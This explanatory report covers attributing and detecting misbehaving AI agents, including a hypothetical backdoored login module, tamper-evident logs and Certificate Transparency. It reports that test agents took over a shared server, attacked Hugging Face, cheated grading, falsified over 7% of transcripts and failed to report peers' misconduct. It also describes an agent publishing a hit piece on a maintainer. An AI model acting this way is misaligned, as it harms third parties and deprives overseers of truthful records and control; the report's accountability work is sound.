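# Attributing and detecting misbehavior in open populations of AI agents

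## Detection, attribution and open populations of agents

An AI agent is a running AI system that pursues a task by using software tools and exchanging messages. Most current agents pair a large language model with a control program, called the harness. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness carries it out, and the outcome goes back to the model as input for the next step. Such agents increasingly deal with strangers' agents on marketplaces, code-sharing sites and the open web.

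When an AI agent in an open population causes harm, somebody has to find out which agent acted and who runs it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025), a summary of a workshop of lawyers, former officials and engineers, warns of a growing "traceability crisis", because login and logging systems assume an identifiable human behind each action. Researchers in distributed computing, the study of how separate computers work together over a network, have worked for more than forty years on the related problem of machines that may fail or cheat. Their tools include logs that reveal tampering, checks that participants run on each other, cryptographic keys and defenses against fake identities. Each tool depends on assumptions that may not hold for a population of AI agents.

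### The task market and the agent A17

In a hypothetical market, buyers post jobs and AI agents compete to do them. The market has 1,000 agents, 100 of them dishonest, and anyone can register an agent, withdraw it or run more copies of it. A buyer asks for a login module for an online shop. An agent registered as A17 delivers working code, the code passes the buyer's tests, and the market releases the payment. Three weeks later, after A17's account has closed, an engineer at the shop finds a backdoor in the module, a hidden second password that opens any customer's account.

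The market's staff are the overseer, the party responsible for finding and responding to misbehavior. In other settings the overseer could be a regulator, an appointed auditor or the vendor (the company that hosts the model an agent calls). The staff have the file, the messages that came with it and an account name they can no longer trace to anyone. If they excluded one of the remaining agents at random, they would pick a dishonest one about one time in ten.

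The question "who did it?" can be ambiguous. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household that lets an AI assistant speed up its internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, the copies bring in models from other companies, and one of the agents routes traffic through a defense contractor's network. When the FBI calls, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody claims the one that approved the route. The assistant and its copies could be counted as one agent or as eighteen. For A17 there are at least five answers, and each gives the market something different to act on.

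| Level | Who did it, in A17's case | What the market can do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that wrote the code, which many honest agents also use | Report the problem to the vendor |
| Instance | The one running copy that wrote the module, since shut down | Stop it, had it still been running |
| Key | The cryptographic key that signed the delivery | Refuse further work under that key |
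| Account | A17's account on the market, and a separate account with the vendor | Freeze payments and ask who opened the account |
| Operator | The person or organization that deployed A17 and controlled its instructions, tools and software | Question, warn, exclude or sue |

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) defines agent attribution as determining the operator responsible for deploying an agent, but the tracing method it proposes ends at an account with the vendor. To get from the account to the operator, an authority with legal powers can ask the vendor for the customer's details, which are only as reliable as the vendor's checks on its customers.

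Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which links an action to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which picks out the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. They want thick identification for deterrence, because punishing one agent for what another did changes nothing if the guilty agent does not care. That argument matters most where no human could have foreseen or prevented what the agent did, and it assumes that agents respond to sanctions roughly as firms do. The buyer with a backdoor in the shop needs thin identification first, since compensation has to come from somebody with money.

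### From detection to liability

Detection means establishing that some agent broke a rule or caused harm. Attribution links the harmful action to an instance, a key, an account or an operator. Detection can succeed without attribution, as a case from February 2026 shows. A GitHub account named crabby-rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected the code, the agent behind the account published a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026). The post and the account were public, but Shambaugh reported days later in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that nobody had claimed the agent. Its operator later came forward, but anonymously. According to a later installment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator had switched the agent between models from several providers, so that no single company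 could see everything it did.

Tang and Saadé (2026) point out in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* that defenders can isolate a system, repair a flaw or withdraw access without knowing who was behind the activity. The shop can delete the backdoor immediately, but that will not recover its money or keep the same operator from selling the same module to the next shop.

Causal responsibility is a separate question, although Reid and colleagues include it in their definition of attribution. Suppose that the shop's customer data leaks a week after the delivery, and the shop's records show that a thief got in with an employee's stolen password and never touched the backdoor. The market can firmly link the backdoor to A17, which broke the rules but did not cause the leak. A signature on a file can establish who delivered it, but determining whether the delivery made a difference to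 the harm requires evidence about what would have happened without it.

Causing harm does not settle legal liability either. Suppose that the thief did use the backdoor, and that A17 wrote it because a web page it consulted contained a hidden instruction to do so. A17's operator had given it an ordinary task and tested it carefully. A17's action caused the loss, but a court may still find that the operator was not negligent. Tang and Saadé observe that traditional liability relies on foreseeability, authorization and control, which are hard to apply to an agent that chooses its own steps. They list the developer, the platform, the deploying organization, the principal and the outside manipulator as parties who might be liable. Under strict liability, which does not depend on fault, the operator could be liable on the same facts. Lawmakers and courts must choose between such rules, and logs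 cannot settle that choice. But as Arbel and colleagues argue, a negligence inquiry cannot begin until someone has identified the AI that acted and linked it to a human.

An operator's intent affects how hard it is to trace an agent's misbehavior to them. Chocron and colleagues distinguish operators who want the harm from those whose agents cause it unintentionally, such as a firm whose customer-retention agent finds that guilt-inducing messages reduce cancellations and escalates to harassment. They assume that well-meaning operators don't try to evade tracing. Arbel and colleagues argue that anyone who deploys an agent risks liability, so even a careful operator would rather be hard to find. If Arbel and colleagues are right, even honest operators won't consistently identify themselves voluntarily.

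### What an open population takes from an overseer

An open population of agents has no fixed membership list, and agents can enter, leave and multiply without permission. The closest formal treatment comes from research on blockchains, which are networks where computers owned by strangers maintain a shared record. *Permissionless Consensus* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2023) identifies three challenges: nobody knows in advance who will take part, participants can start or stop at any time, and each can use any number of identifiers. In the older "permissioned" setting, the designers fix the list of participants, with one identifier each, before the system starts.

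When agents can join freely, the overseer has no membership list. The market's staff cannot identify a culprit by elimination, because the culprit may be a participant who registered for one afternoon. A voting rule that requires two thirds of the participants to agree also has no definite threshold when nobody knows how many participants there are.

When agents can leave freely, an overseer may have no one to question. Once A17 has left, it cannot explain itself, return the payment or lose its place on the market. Silence is also hard to interpret, because an agent that doesn't reply may have left, be stalling or have a slow connection. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that when participants may drop out unannounced and messages may be delayed for unpredictably long periods, no protocol can reliably bring the participants to agreement, even if every one of them is honest. The theorem concerns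 agreement, not blame, but an overseer who wants to treat silence as guilt faces the same uncertainty.

When agents can be copied freely, identities no longer match actors one to one. Many instances can share a key, so the key does not identify which of them acted. One party can also hold many keys and pose as a crowd, which is called a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. Reid and colleagues cite the figure as some evidence of fabricated identities. The ratio alone does not prove deception, since a person may run many agents openly, but it shows that the number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of people.

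A population can have one of these freedoms without the others. A market that checks passports at registration has a membership list, but A17 can still leave. Openness also comes in degrees. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden order networks by how much information a protocol has about who is present, from none, as in Bitcoin, to a complete list fixed in advance. The task market falls between these extremes because its staff have a list of registered accounts but cannot tell which accounts have a live agent behind them or how many operators control them.

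A company that runs 1,000 agents of its own is in a far better position to trace misbehavior. It issues every identifier, keeps the logs, can freeze a suspect instance before it disappears, and is itself the operator. It knows which agents could be involved, but finding the fault can still take work because an error may pass through a long chain of agents. Reid and colleagues also note that some failures arise from the interaction between agents and have no single point of origin. They place "federated" arrangements, in which several organizations accept common rules and shared infrastructure, between the company fleet and the open web.

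In an open population, nobody may have the standing to issue identities to every agent. Commercial platforms can issue them to their own agents, but agents on private machines have no comparable issuer. Without identities, an agent that cheats can return as a different one. Chocron and colleagues hold that investigators can still trace single cases to a culprit through platform records, payments and legal process, even though the victim and the vendor hold different parts of the evidence. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the link to OpenAI emerged when two separate investigations connected. Reid and colleagues' conclusion that attribution "collapses" without identity is therefore too strong for single cases. In Chocron and colleagues' view, attribution fails when there are many cases, because each needs its own investigation across several organizations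 and agents can produce incidents faster than people can reconstruct them.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

Most technical remedies start from two cryptographic tools. The first is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash, that serves as the file's fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, and both are 64 characters long. The same input always gives the same hash, the slightest change gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. If the market stored the hash of A17's module on the day of delivery, the buyer can hash the file again three weeks later and compare the two. A match shows that the backdoor was there on delivery, because the hash would have changed if the shop's own engineer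 had added it afterwards.

A digital signature ties a file to a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows how this works. Suppose A17's public key is the numbers 33 and 3, its private key is 7, and the hash of the module is 4.

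- To sign, A17 raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and keeps the remainder after division by 33. That remainder, 16, is the signature.
- To check, the buyer raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and again keeps the remainder after division by 33. The result is 4, which matches the hash.

If someone changes the module and its hash becomes 5, the check still gives 4, so the signature fails. The scheme is safe only as long as outsiders cannot work out the private key from the public one. In this example they easily can, because 33 is 3 times 11 and the private key can be computed from those factors. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor in a practical amount of time.

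A valid signature therefore shows that someone with A17's private key signed this exact file. The buyer cannot have forged it to frame A17, and A17's operator can disown it only by claiming that someone else had the key. The signature does not identify the signer. Any program can quickly generate a new key pair without permission. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) models this by giving each participant a possibly infinite set of public keys. It also assumes that no participant knows another's private keys. This second assumption is shakier than the first for AI agents, because an agent that copies itself to another machine can copy its private key too.

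### Byzantine faults

Distributed computing also has terms for different kinds of misbehavior. A participant with a crash fault stops. One with an omission fault fails to send or receive some of its messages. A Byzantine fault is any departure from the agreed behavior, including lying and telling different parties different things. If A17 signs one test report for the buyer and a contradictory one for the market's staff, it commits a Byzantine fault, and the two signed reports together prove it.

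The term applies regardless of motive, so it covers an agent hijacked by a malicious web page as well as an agent whose operator planned the theft. But it assumes an agreed behavior to depart from. The backdoor is a fault because the market's rules forbid hidden access. If the rules had required only that the buyer's tests pass, A17 would have followed them.

After the account is closed, the market's staff still have a signed module, a log of messages and a public key. How useful this evidence is depends on the answers to four questions. Did anyone change the log after the delivery? Who checks it, given that the market may prefer a quiet outcome? Whose key signed the module, and which model and operator were using that key? How many parties control the keys on the market, since the 100 dishonest agents could belong to 100 operators or to one?

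## What investigators could attribute in the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

An intrusion in July 2026 raised the same questions as A17's backdoor but left far better records. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an agent must exploit a known vulnerability in a program and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each intended to work alone in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). But the agents shared one service, a store of software packages named Artifactory, where they could leave notes for each other. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

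Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents looked for ways to cheat the grading instead, and some hoped to find useful material on Hugging Face.

### A week without a culprit

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to ExploitGym and an earlier message board. They let the test run on. |
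| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing on July 7. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face cuts off their access on July 13. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
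| July 19 | An alert draws OpenAI's attention to suspicious activity in its own systems. |
| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI learns that its own agents were probably responsible. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part publicly. |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days but could not attribute it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blamed an autonomous agent system that had worked through many short-lived sandboxes. Even with more than 17,000 logged events, the company did not know which model the system used. It could have been a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

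Attribution was difficult partly because the agents used other people's accounts. They used access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, and they ran commands from a sandbox that an unrelated customer had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company. They kept credentials and attack files in another person's storage account, at a company that OpenAI does not name. Tracing any of these accounts to its owner would have led investigators to someone who had nothing to do with the attack.

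Hugging Face's evidence was also a poor guide to how many agents took part and what they wanted. The company later reconstructed a timeline of about 17,600 actions, using logs it had recovered from the rented sandbox. The timeline's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), refers throughout to "the agent", in the singular, and gives its inferred motive as stealing the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, counted about 700 attackers. They had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly wanting to learn how the grader worked and about 30 as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' work. The investigators had no time to check those labels closely, and the two motives often overlapped, but Hugging Face could hardly have distinguished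 them at all from its logs.

A routine request linked the attack to OpenAI. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the borrowed storage account and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them during its own response, and its investigation had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Each clue was weak on its own, because an outside attacker could have broken into OpenAI's server and used it as a relay. Taking the clues together, both companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favorite detail.

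A wrong guess during that week could have had serious consequences. Schneier says the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis, and nothing in Hugging Face's July 16 disclosure ruled out such a company. He also asks why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI, now known to be the operator, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

### Shared credentials and missed alerts

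OpenAI had deliberately given many of its test agents the same Artifactory credential, so investigators could not tell from a log entry under that credential which agent instance had acted. The credential also let the agents write to the early message board without breaking in. OpenAI withdrew it from new test runs on July 5 and 6, before the attack on Hugging Face. Agents then found another way to post through a part of Artifactory that, according to Willison, required no login.

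It is unclear how much the shared credential slowed the investigation. Responders still traced unusual network scanning to ExploitGym and the message board on June 27, so OpenAI had the main warning sign two weeks before the break-in. The longer delay came from how people handled the alerts. Around May 26, an internal team had already seen an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI acknowledges that even after the July outage, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that the board existed or why communication between agents mattered.

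OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. It estimates, with hindsight, that the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But a page helps only if somebody acts on it, and the June 27 alert had also reached people. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, which more directly addresses the failure to act on alerts.

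### Tracing messages to agents

OpenAI invited three outside investigators to study the agents' behavior: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises between late July and mid-August. They worked from a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording an agent's actions and reasoning during one run.

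The first transcripts, about 285 that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, were a misleadingly small sample. To see how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for their authors. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators traced only three of these to their authors. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

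For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected because the run contained the message board's name. This set overlapped with the earlier one. An AI analyst then tried to trace a new random sample of 100 messages.

- For 93 messages, it found the exact action that had posted the message.
- For six more, it identified the agent but not the action. In most of these cases the transcript had broken off early or a system reset had erased part of it.
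- For one message, it found no author.

Only one message in the sample of 100 was untraceable, but the true share could still be as high as about 5%. The test also covers only messages on the main board. Agents sometimes passed files through other services, though the investigators believe this was a small minority of their communication. Within those limits, the result is strong evidence that attribution to individual instances is possible when investigators have both the messages and the agents' own records. The board was also an independent check on the transcripts. Without it, the investigators would have had no easy way to discover that the first set of transcripts left out most of the attack.

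Agents on the board chose their own handles, and the investigators were at first unsure whether each handle belonged to one agent. They initially mistook "PHASEONE", part of a prominent agent's handle, for a phase in a project. Using the fuller transcripts, they confirmed that a handle usually referred to one agent, though there were occasional cases of mistaken identity.

The investigators also had to reconstruct the order of events. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators relied on moments when an agent happened to learn the real time, such as from a web server's reply, and estimated the rest. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them. The median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Errors that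 large can make the wrong agent appear to have acted first, and they were most likely where known times were sparse.

### AI analysts and their errors

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, because most were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is about $300 per transcript, excluding labor.

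The AI analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One omitted a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-looking description, but did not make clear that the agent was being deceptive. When the investigators asked a different AI analyst to review the episode, it suggested that this account might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

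Wijk and colleagues found that the analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which matters for attribution because a sympathetic summary can make an attacker look like a bystander. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, so it sometimes reviewed the conduct of its own copies. The investigators saw no analyst lie, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that an investigation of this size was infeasible in the time they had without AI help.

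When Hugging Face submitted the attackers' commands to commercial models for analysis, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model running on its own machines. The outside investigators at OpenAI ran into similar blocks until OpenAI lifted them.

### Records that agents had falsified

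More than 7% of the transcripts, at least 96 of them, contained falsified records of tool use that did not match what the agent had done or what result it had received. The agents believed that an automated grader would check their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI had not set up such a check.

All the falsified records the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. They searched for subtler forgeries and found none, but could not rule them out, because a good forgery is designed to be hard to detect. They doubted there were many, because they would have expected to see some attempts that were better than the crude tests but short of a perfect forgery. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on how good the search was, and an earlier AI search for deception had missed all the falsified records.

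Wijk and colleagues found altered results in transcripts that OpenAI had given them, although OpenAI states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true if OpenAI had not observed those cases, or if its graders and monitors use a different record from the transcripts.

OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it, so the copy may not match what was originally posted. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed. They thought it unlikely that agents had materially changed the record, which a tamper-evident log would have let them check.

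The investigators found only rare and weak signs in the agents' reasoning that the agents cared about hiding from people. An operator who wanted to avoid blame would have a stronger motive to falsify records than these agents had, and would control the machine that stored those records.

### Agents that noticed and did not report

Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. Some held back from particular steps, and at least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases, less than half a percent of the transcripts, in which an agent considered alerting a human about other agents' misconduct, and none of those agents did so.

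According to an AI analyst's summary, the agents considered reporting to be outside their task or saw no easy way to reach anyone. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead. One asked the other agents for urgent containment after it saw a private key in a log. The search may have missed cases, but an overseer who had relied on these agents to report each other would have learned nothing. This incident doesn't show whether agents would report more often if they had a clear channel and were told to use it.

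### The agents' own signatures

The agents eventually ran into an attribution problem among themselves. Anyone could post under any handle, and some messages were orders to start, hold or cancel a shared operation. Around 07:00 UTC on July 13, an agent admitted that it had confused two handles, accidentally posted as another agent and set off an unwanted action. Another agent noted in its reasoning that an impostor could do the same on purpose.

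Within about half an hour, an agent with the handle CDA23 had published a public key and begun to sign its messages. Others copied the idea, and by the end of the day at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, under 1% of the messages on the board. Some agents checked the signatures before they acted. At least one apparently did not. It noted that a message looked signed, wondered whether to verify it, ran the script anyway, and then reported that it had acted on "signed" authorization.

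The signatures could not show that a key's owner was the agent that had used the handle before July 13, because the scheme had no root of trust (an accepted authority to vouch for the first key). An impostor who published a key first could have claimed the handle and produced valid signatures from then on. The scheme would have prevented another accidental mix-up, as long as recipients checked the signatures.

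### Why this was an easier case than an open population

OpenAI ran the agents, supplied their models and hosted the message board. It therefore held nearly all the records the investigators needed, including the agents' reasoning, which an outsider would rarely see. When the first transcripts proved incomplete, OpenAI could supply the rest.

The outside investigators still had to trust OpenAI on several points. They had no direct access to its systems, and they could not question the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. It assured them that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign of redaction.

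In A17's case, the buyer, the market and the vendor each hold part of the evidence. If A17's operator kept a full transcript, it is on the operator's own machine. The market cannot identify the operator, who could have deleted the transcript the day the account closed.

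## Tamper-evident logs

A tamper-evident log lets readers detect later changes and deletions but cannot prevent them. Suppose A17's operator had kept such a log and given the market a short fingerprint of it every day. The operator could still have destroyed the log when the account closed, but any rewritten version would not have matched the market's fingerprints. The log's keeper, the party that stores it and adds entries, could be A17's operator, the market or an outside company.

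### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each new hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash:

C_i = H(C_{i−1} ‖ X_i)

Here X_i is entry number i, H is a hash function, C_i is the hash after entry i, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The hash after entry 5 therefore depends on all five entries.

A toy version makes this easy to check by hand. A number stands for each entry, and the starting hash is 0. Each new hash is the remainder when 10 times the previous hash, plus the entry's number, is divided by 97. If A17's operator later replaces entry 3, which records the code for the second password, with something harmless, the entry's number changes from 78 to 20.

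| Entry in A17's log | Number | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accepts the job | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Reads the buyer's specification | 45 | 68 | 68 |
| 3. Writes the password check | 78, later 20 | 79 | 21 |
| 4. Runs the buyer's tests | 33 | 47 | 49 |
| 5. Delivers the module | 58 | 43 | 63 |

If the operator changes entry 3 but leaves the old hashes in place, anyone who recomputes them finds a mismatch at entry 3. A more careful operator recomputes the last three hashes as well, and the altered log then passes every internal check. Only someone who kept the original final hash, 43, can tell that anything changed. (With a toy hash this weak, unlike SHA-256, the operator could also find a different entry that gives the same hash.)

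Someone other than the operator therefore has to hold a copy of the latest hash, or log head. The head also needs the operator's signature, or the operator could claim that the market invented the number 43. A signature without an outside copy doesn't help, because the operator can just as easily sign 63. Even with both, a head protects only the entries that came before it. If the market collects one head a day, the operator has up to a day to rewrite the newest entries.

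### Merkle trees

Hash chains are slow to check because a reader has to work through every later entry to confirm that an old one belongs under the current head. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) consider a log of 80 million entries. Checking a randomly chosen entry with a hash chain would require 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB of data, while their design needs about 3 KB.

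It uses a Merkle tree. The keeper hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, which serves as the log head. Suppose three more entries follow A17's five:

```
                  head (1–8)
            1–4                 5–8
        1–2     3–4         5–6     7–8
       1   2   3   4       5   6   7   8
```

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. To prove that entry 3 is in a log of eight entries, the keeper supplies the hashes of entry 4, of pair 1–2 and of group 5–8. The reader hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and compares the final hash with the signed head. This proof contains three hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A proof for a log of about a million entries contains 20 hashes, which is 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

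A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log only added entries to an older one. Suppose the market kept the head from when the log had five entries. The keeper supplies the hashes of group 1–4, entry 5, entry 6 and pair 7–8. Combining the first two must give the old head, and combining all four must give the new one. If the operator had since replaced entry 3, the hash of group 1–4 would be different, and no set of hashes could produce both heads. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives an upper limit on the length of such a proof, which works out to 21 hashes for a million entries.

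Investigators often want everything that one agent did, without knowing which entries to ask for. Crosby and Wallach extend the tree to handle this. Each point in the tree carries a summary of the entries below it, such as which keys signed them, and the hashes cover the summaries too. The keeper may leave a branch out of its answer only if the summary rules out A17's key, so it cannot omit a matching entry without being detected. The same method lets a keeper delete old entries and prove that it deleted nothing it had to retain. In one test on four million entries, keeping only those from a single server reduced the log to 2.3% of its original size. Because the search relies on how entries are labeled, it would miss anything A17 did under another key.

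### Equivocation

All these proofs are relative to a particular head, and a dishonest keeper can maintain two logs. Suppose the market keeps the log and wants to avoid a scandal. It shows the buyer a version that contains the complaint about the backdoor, and shows a regulator a version that does not. The buyer gets a valid inclusion proof, and the regulator gets valid consistency proofs. This is called equivocation, and neither reader can detect it alone because each version is a well-formed log.

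Readers can detect that a market has shown them different versions of its log by comparing the signed heads they received. If both versions have the same number of entries but the heads differ, the two signatures prove that the market signed two histories. If one version is longer, the readers can demand a consistency proof between the two heads, which the market cannot produce. Its failure to do so is weaker evidence than two contradictory signatures, because the market could blame a technical fault.

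Crosby and Wallach therefore require everyone who adds an entry to send the resulting head to auditors immediately, and they assume that at least one auditor is honest. Alternatively, the keeper can publish its heads where all readers see the same value. Publishing may suit an open population better, because buyers and agents that meet once have little reason to stay in contact and compare heads.

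Every head needs some chance of being checked, but not every auditor has to check every head. If auditors check one head in ten at random, a keeper who tampers 50 times has about a 0.5% chance of escaping notice, while a keeper who tampers once has a 90% chance. Spot checks are therefore good at catching repeated tampering, but A17's operator would have needed to alter the log only once.

### Certificate Transparency

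Certificate Transparency uses Merkle-tree logs to record the certificates that let a browser confirm it has reached the right website. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Several independent organizations now run public logs, so website owners can look for certificates they never requested.

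Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes a case discovered through the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, an authority named Fina issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up websites. Fina said it had been running internal tests. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

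The evidence was public for more than 18 months before outsiders reported the problem. Cloudflare runs one of the logs and sells a service that monitors them, but its own monitoring did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. The monitoring also produced more alerts than staff could review, so the company had not turned it on for every domain. Cloudflare's staff then misjudged the first two reports from outsiders.

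The system also depends on authorities submitting their certificates. Many browsers enforce this by rejecting any certificate without signed receipts from at least two logs. Most programs that look up website addresses don't require receipts, so Fina's certificates would have worked in them even if Fina had left the certificates out of the logs. Cloudflare calls the detection "a lucky one". Enforcement also means that an authority's logging mistakes can make its certificates unusable. In December 2025, *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (agwa.name, 2025) reported that 16 authorities had mishandled a routine move to new logs and issued certificates that some or all major browsers rejected.

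Equivocation, in which a log presents different views to different users, remains a weakness. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that it can defeat the auditing they describe. They leave the remedy to other work and tell users to treat each log as a trusted third party in the meantime.

The task market could take the browser's role and refuse to pay for any delivery without an inclusion proof. Even dishonest agents would then have a reason to log their deliveries. The log would preserve evidence of what A17 delivered and when, but not of how it produced the module.

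### What a log cannot prove

A valid inclusion proof shows that an entry existed when the keeper signed the head, but not that the entry is true. If A17 logs a security scan that it never ran, the tree preserves the false entry as securely as a true one. Many agents in the July attack falsified their own transcripts, and hashing those transcripts afterwards would not have exposed the falsification.

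A log also cannot prove that it contains every action. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reduces this problem for messages between agents by making each signed message cite the earlier messages it responds to. If someone deletes a message after the keeper has sealed that part of the log, the auditor can see the gap and treats it as uncertainty. But the design assumes that agents influence each other only through the recorded channel. Du and Chen state that no auditor working from the record can see influence outside that channel, such as a file left on a shared disk.

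Finally, a log cannot show that its writer was free of outside control. An attacker who takes over the logging machine can write false entries from then on, with correct hashes and valid signatures. Crosby and Wallach describe older designs that protect only the entries made before such a takeover. In their own design, the keeper is untrusted from the start, but whoever submits an entry must still follow the procedure at that moment. If a malicious web page had hijacked A17 before its first entry, the log would still be intact and signed with A17's key, but it would record the work of a hijacked agent.

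### Recording outside the agent's reach

Hashing protects an entry only once it is in the log, so whoever writes the entries decides what can later be proved from it. If A17 writes its own entries, it can leave out the second password. A separate component therefore has to observe each action, write the entry and sign it with a key that A17 cannot use. That component should also write the entry before the action goes ahead, because otherwise A17 could act first and then disable it.

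Two proposals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, reach similar conclusions. In *AGTP-LOG* (IETF, 2026), the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so an agent cannot forge its own history. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) store records separately from the agent in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. They argue that an agent's own records can be useful, but cannot on their own give outsiders evidence the agent can't disown.

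Separating the recorder from the agent can constrain a misbehaving agent, but a dishonest operator who controls both can switch the recorder off or change its software. To guard against A17's operator, the market has to use its own systems to record events such as the job offer, the messages and the file upload.

Kühlewind and Birkholz have each party record its own side of an interaction, with shared identifiers to link the records. In their example, a user's request for a cheap flight passes through three companies' agents, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be canceled. Comparing the records could show where the request changed. In A17's case, the market's and buyer's records would prove the delivery even if A17's own log omitted it. Only the operator's machine, and perhaps the vendor's record of the model's output, could show A17 writing the second password.

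### A draft format for agent records

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agents' logs. It is an individual submission to the IETF, which has not endorsed it. The August 2026 version expires in February 2027.

Each record identifies the agent, its software version and the session. It assigns the action to one of seven types, such as a tool call, a decision or a delegation to another agent. It also gives the outcome and the SHA-256 hash of the previous record. Signatures are optional. An agent that splits into parallel copies has to start a separate session for each one and link to it from the original session, which would help investigators tell instances apart.

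The August version adds a field showing whether the recorder wrote the record before, during or after the action. Under the earlier version, a recorder could write afterwards that a policy check had refused an action, with no evidence that the check had happened in time. Refusals now need a record written in advance. Any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message, also needs one if EU law classes the system as high-risk.

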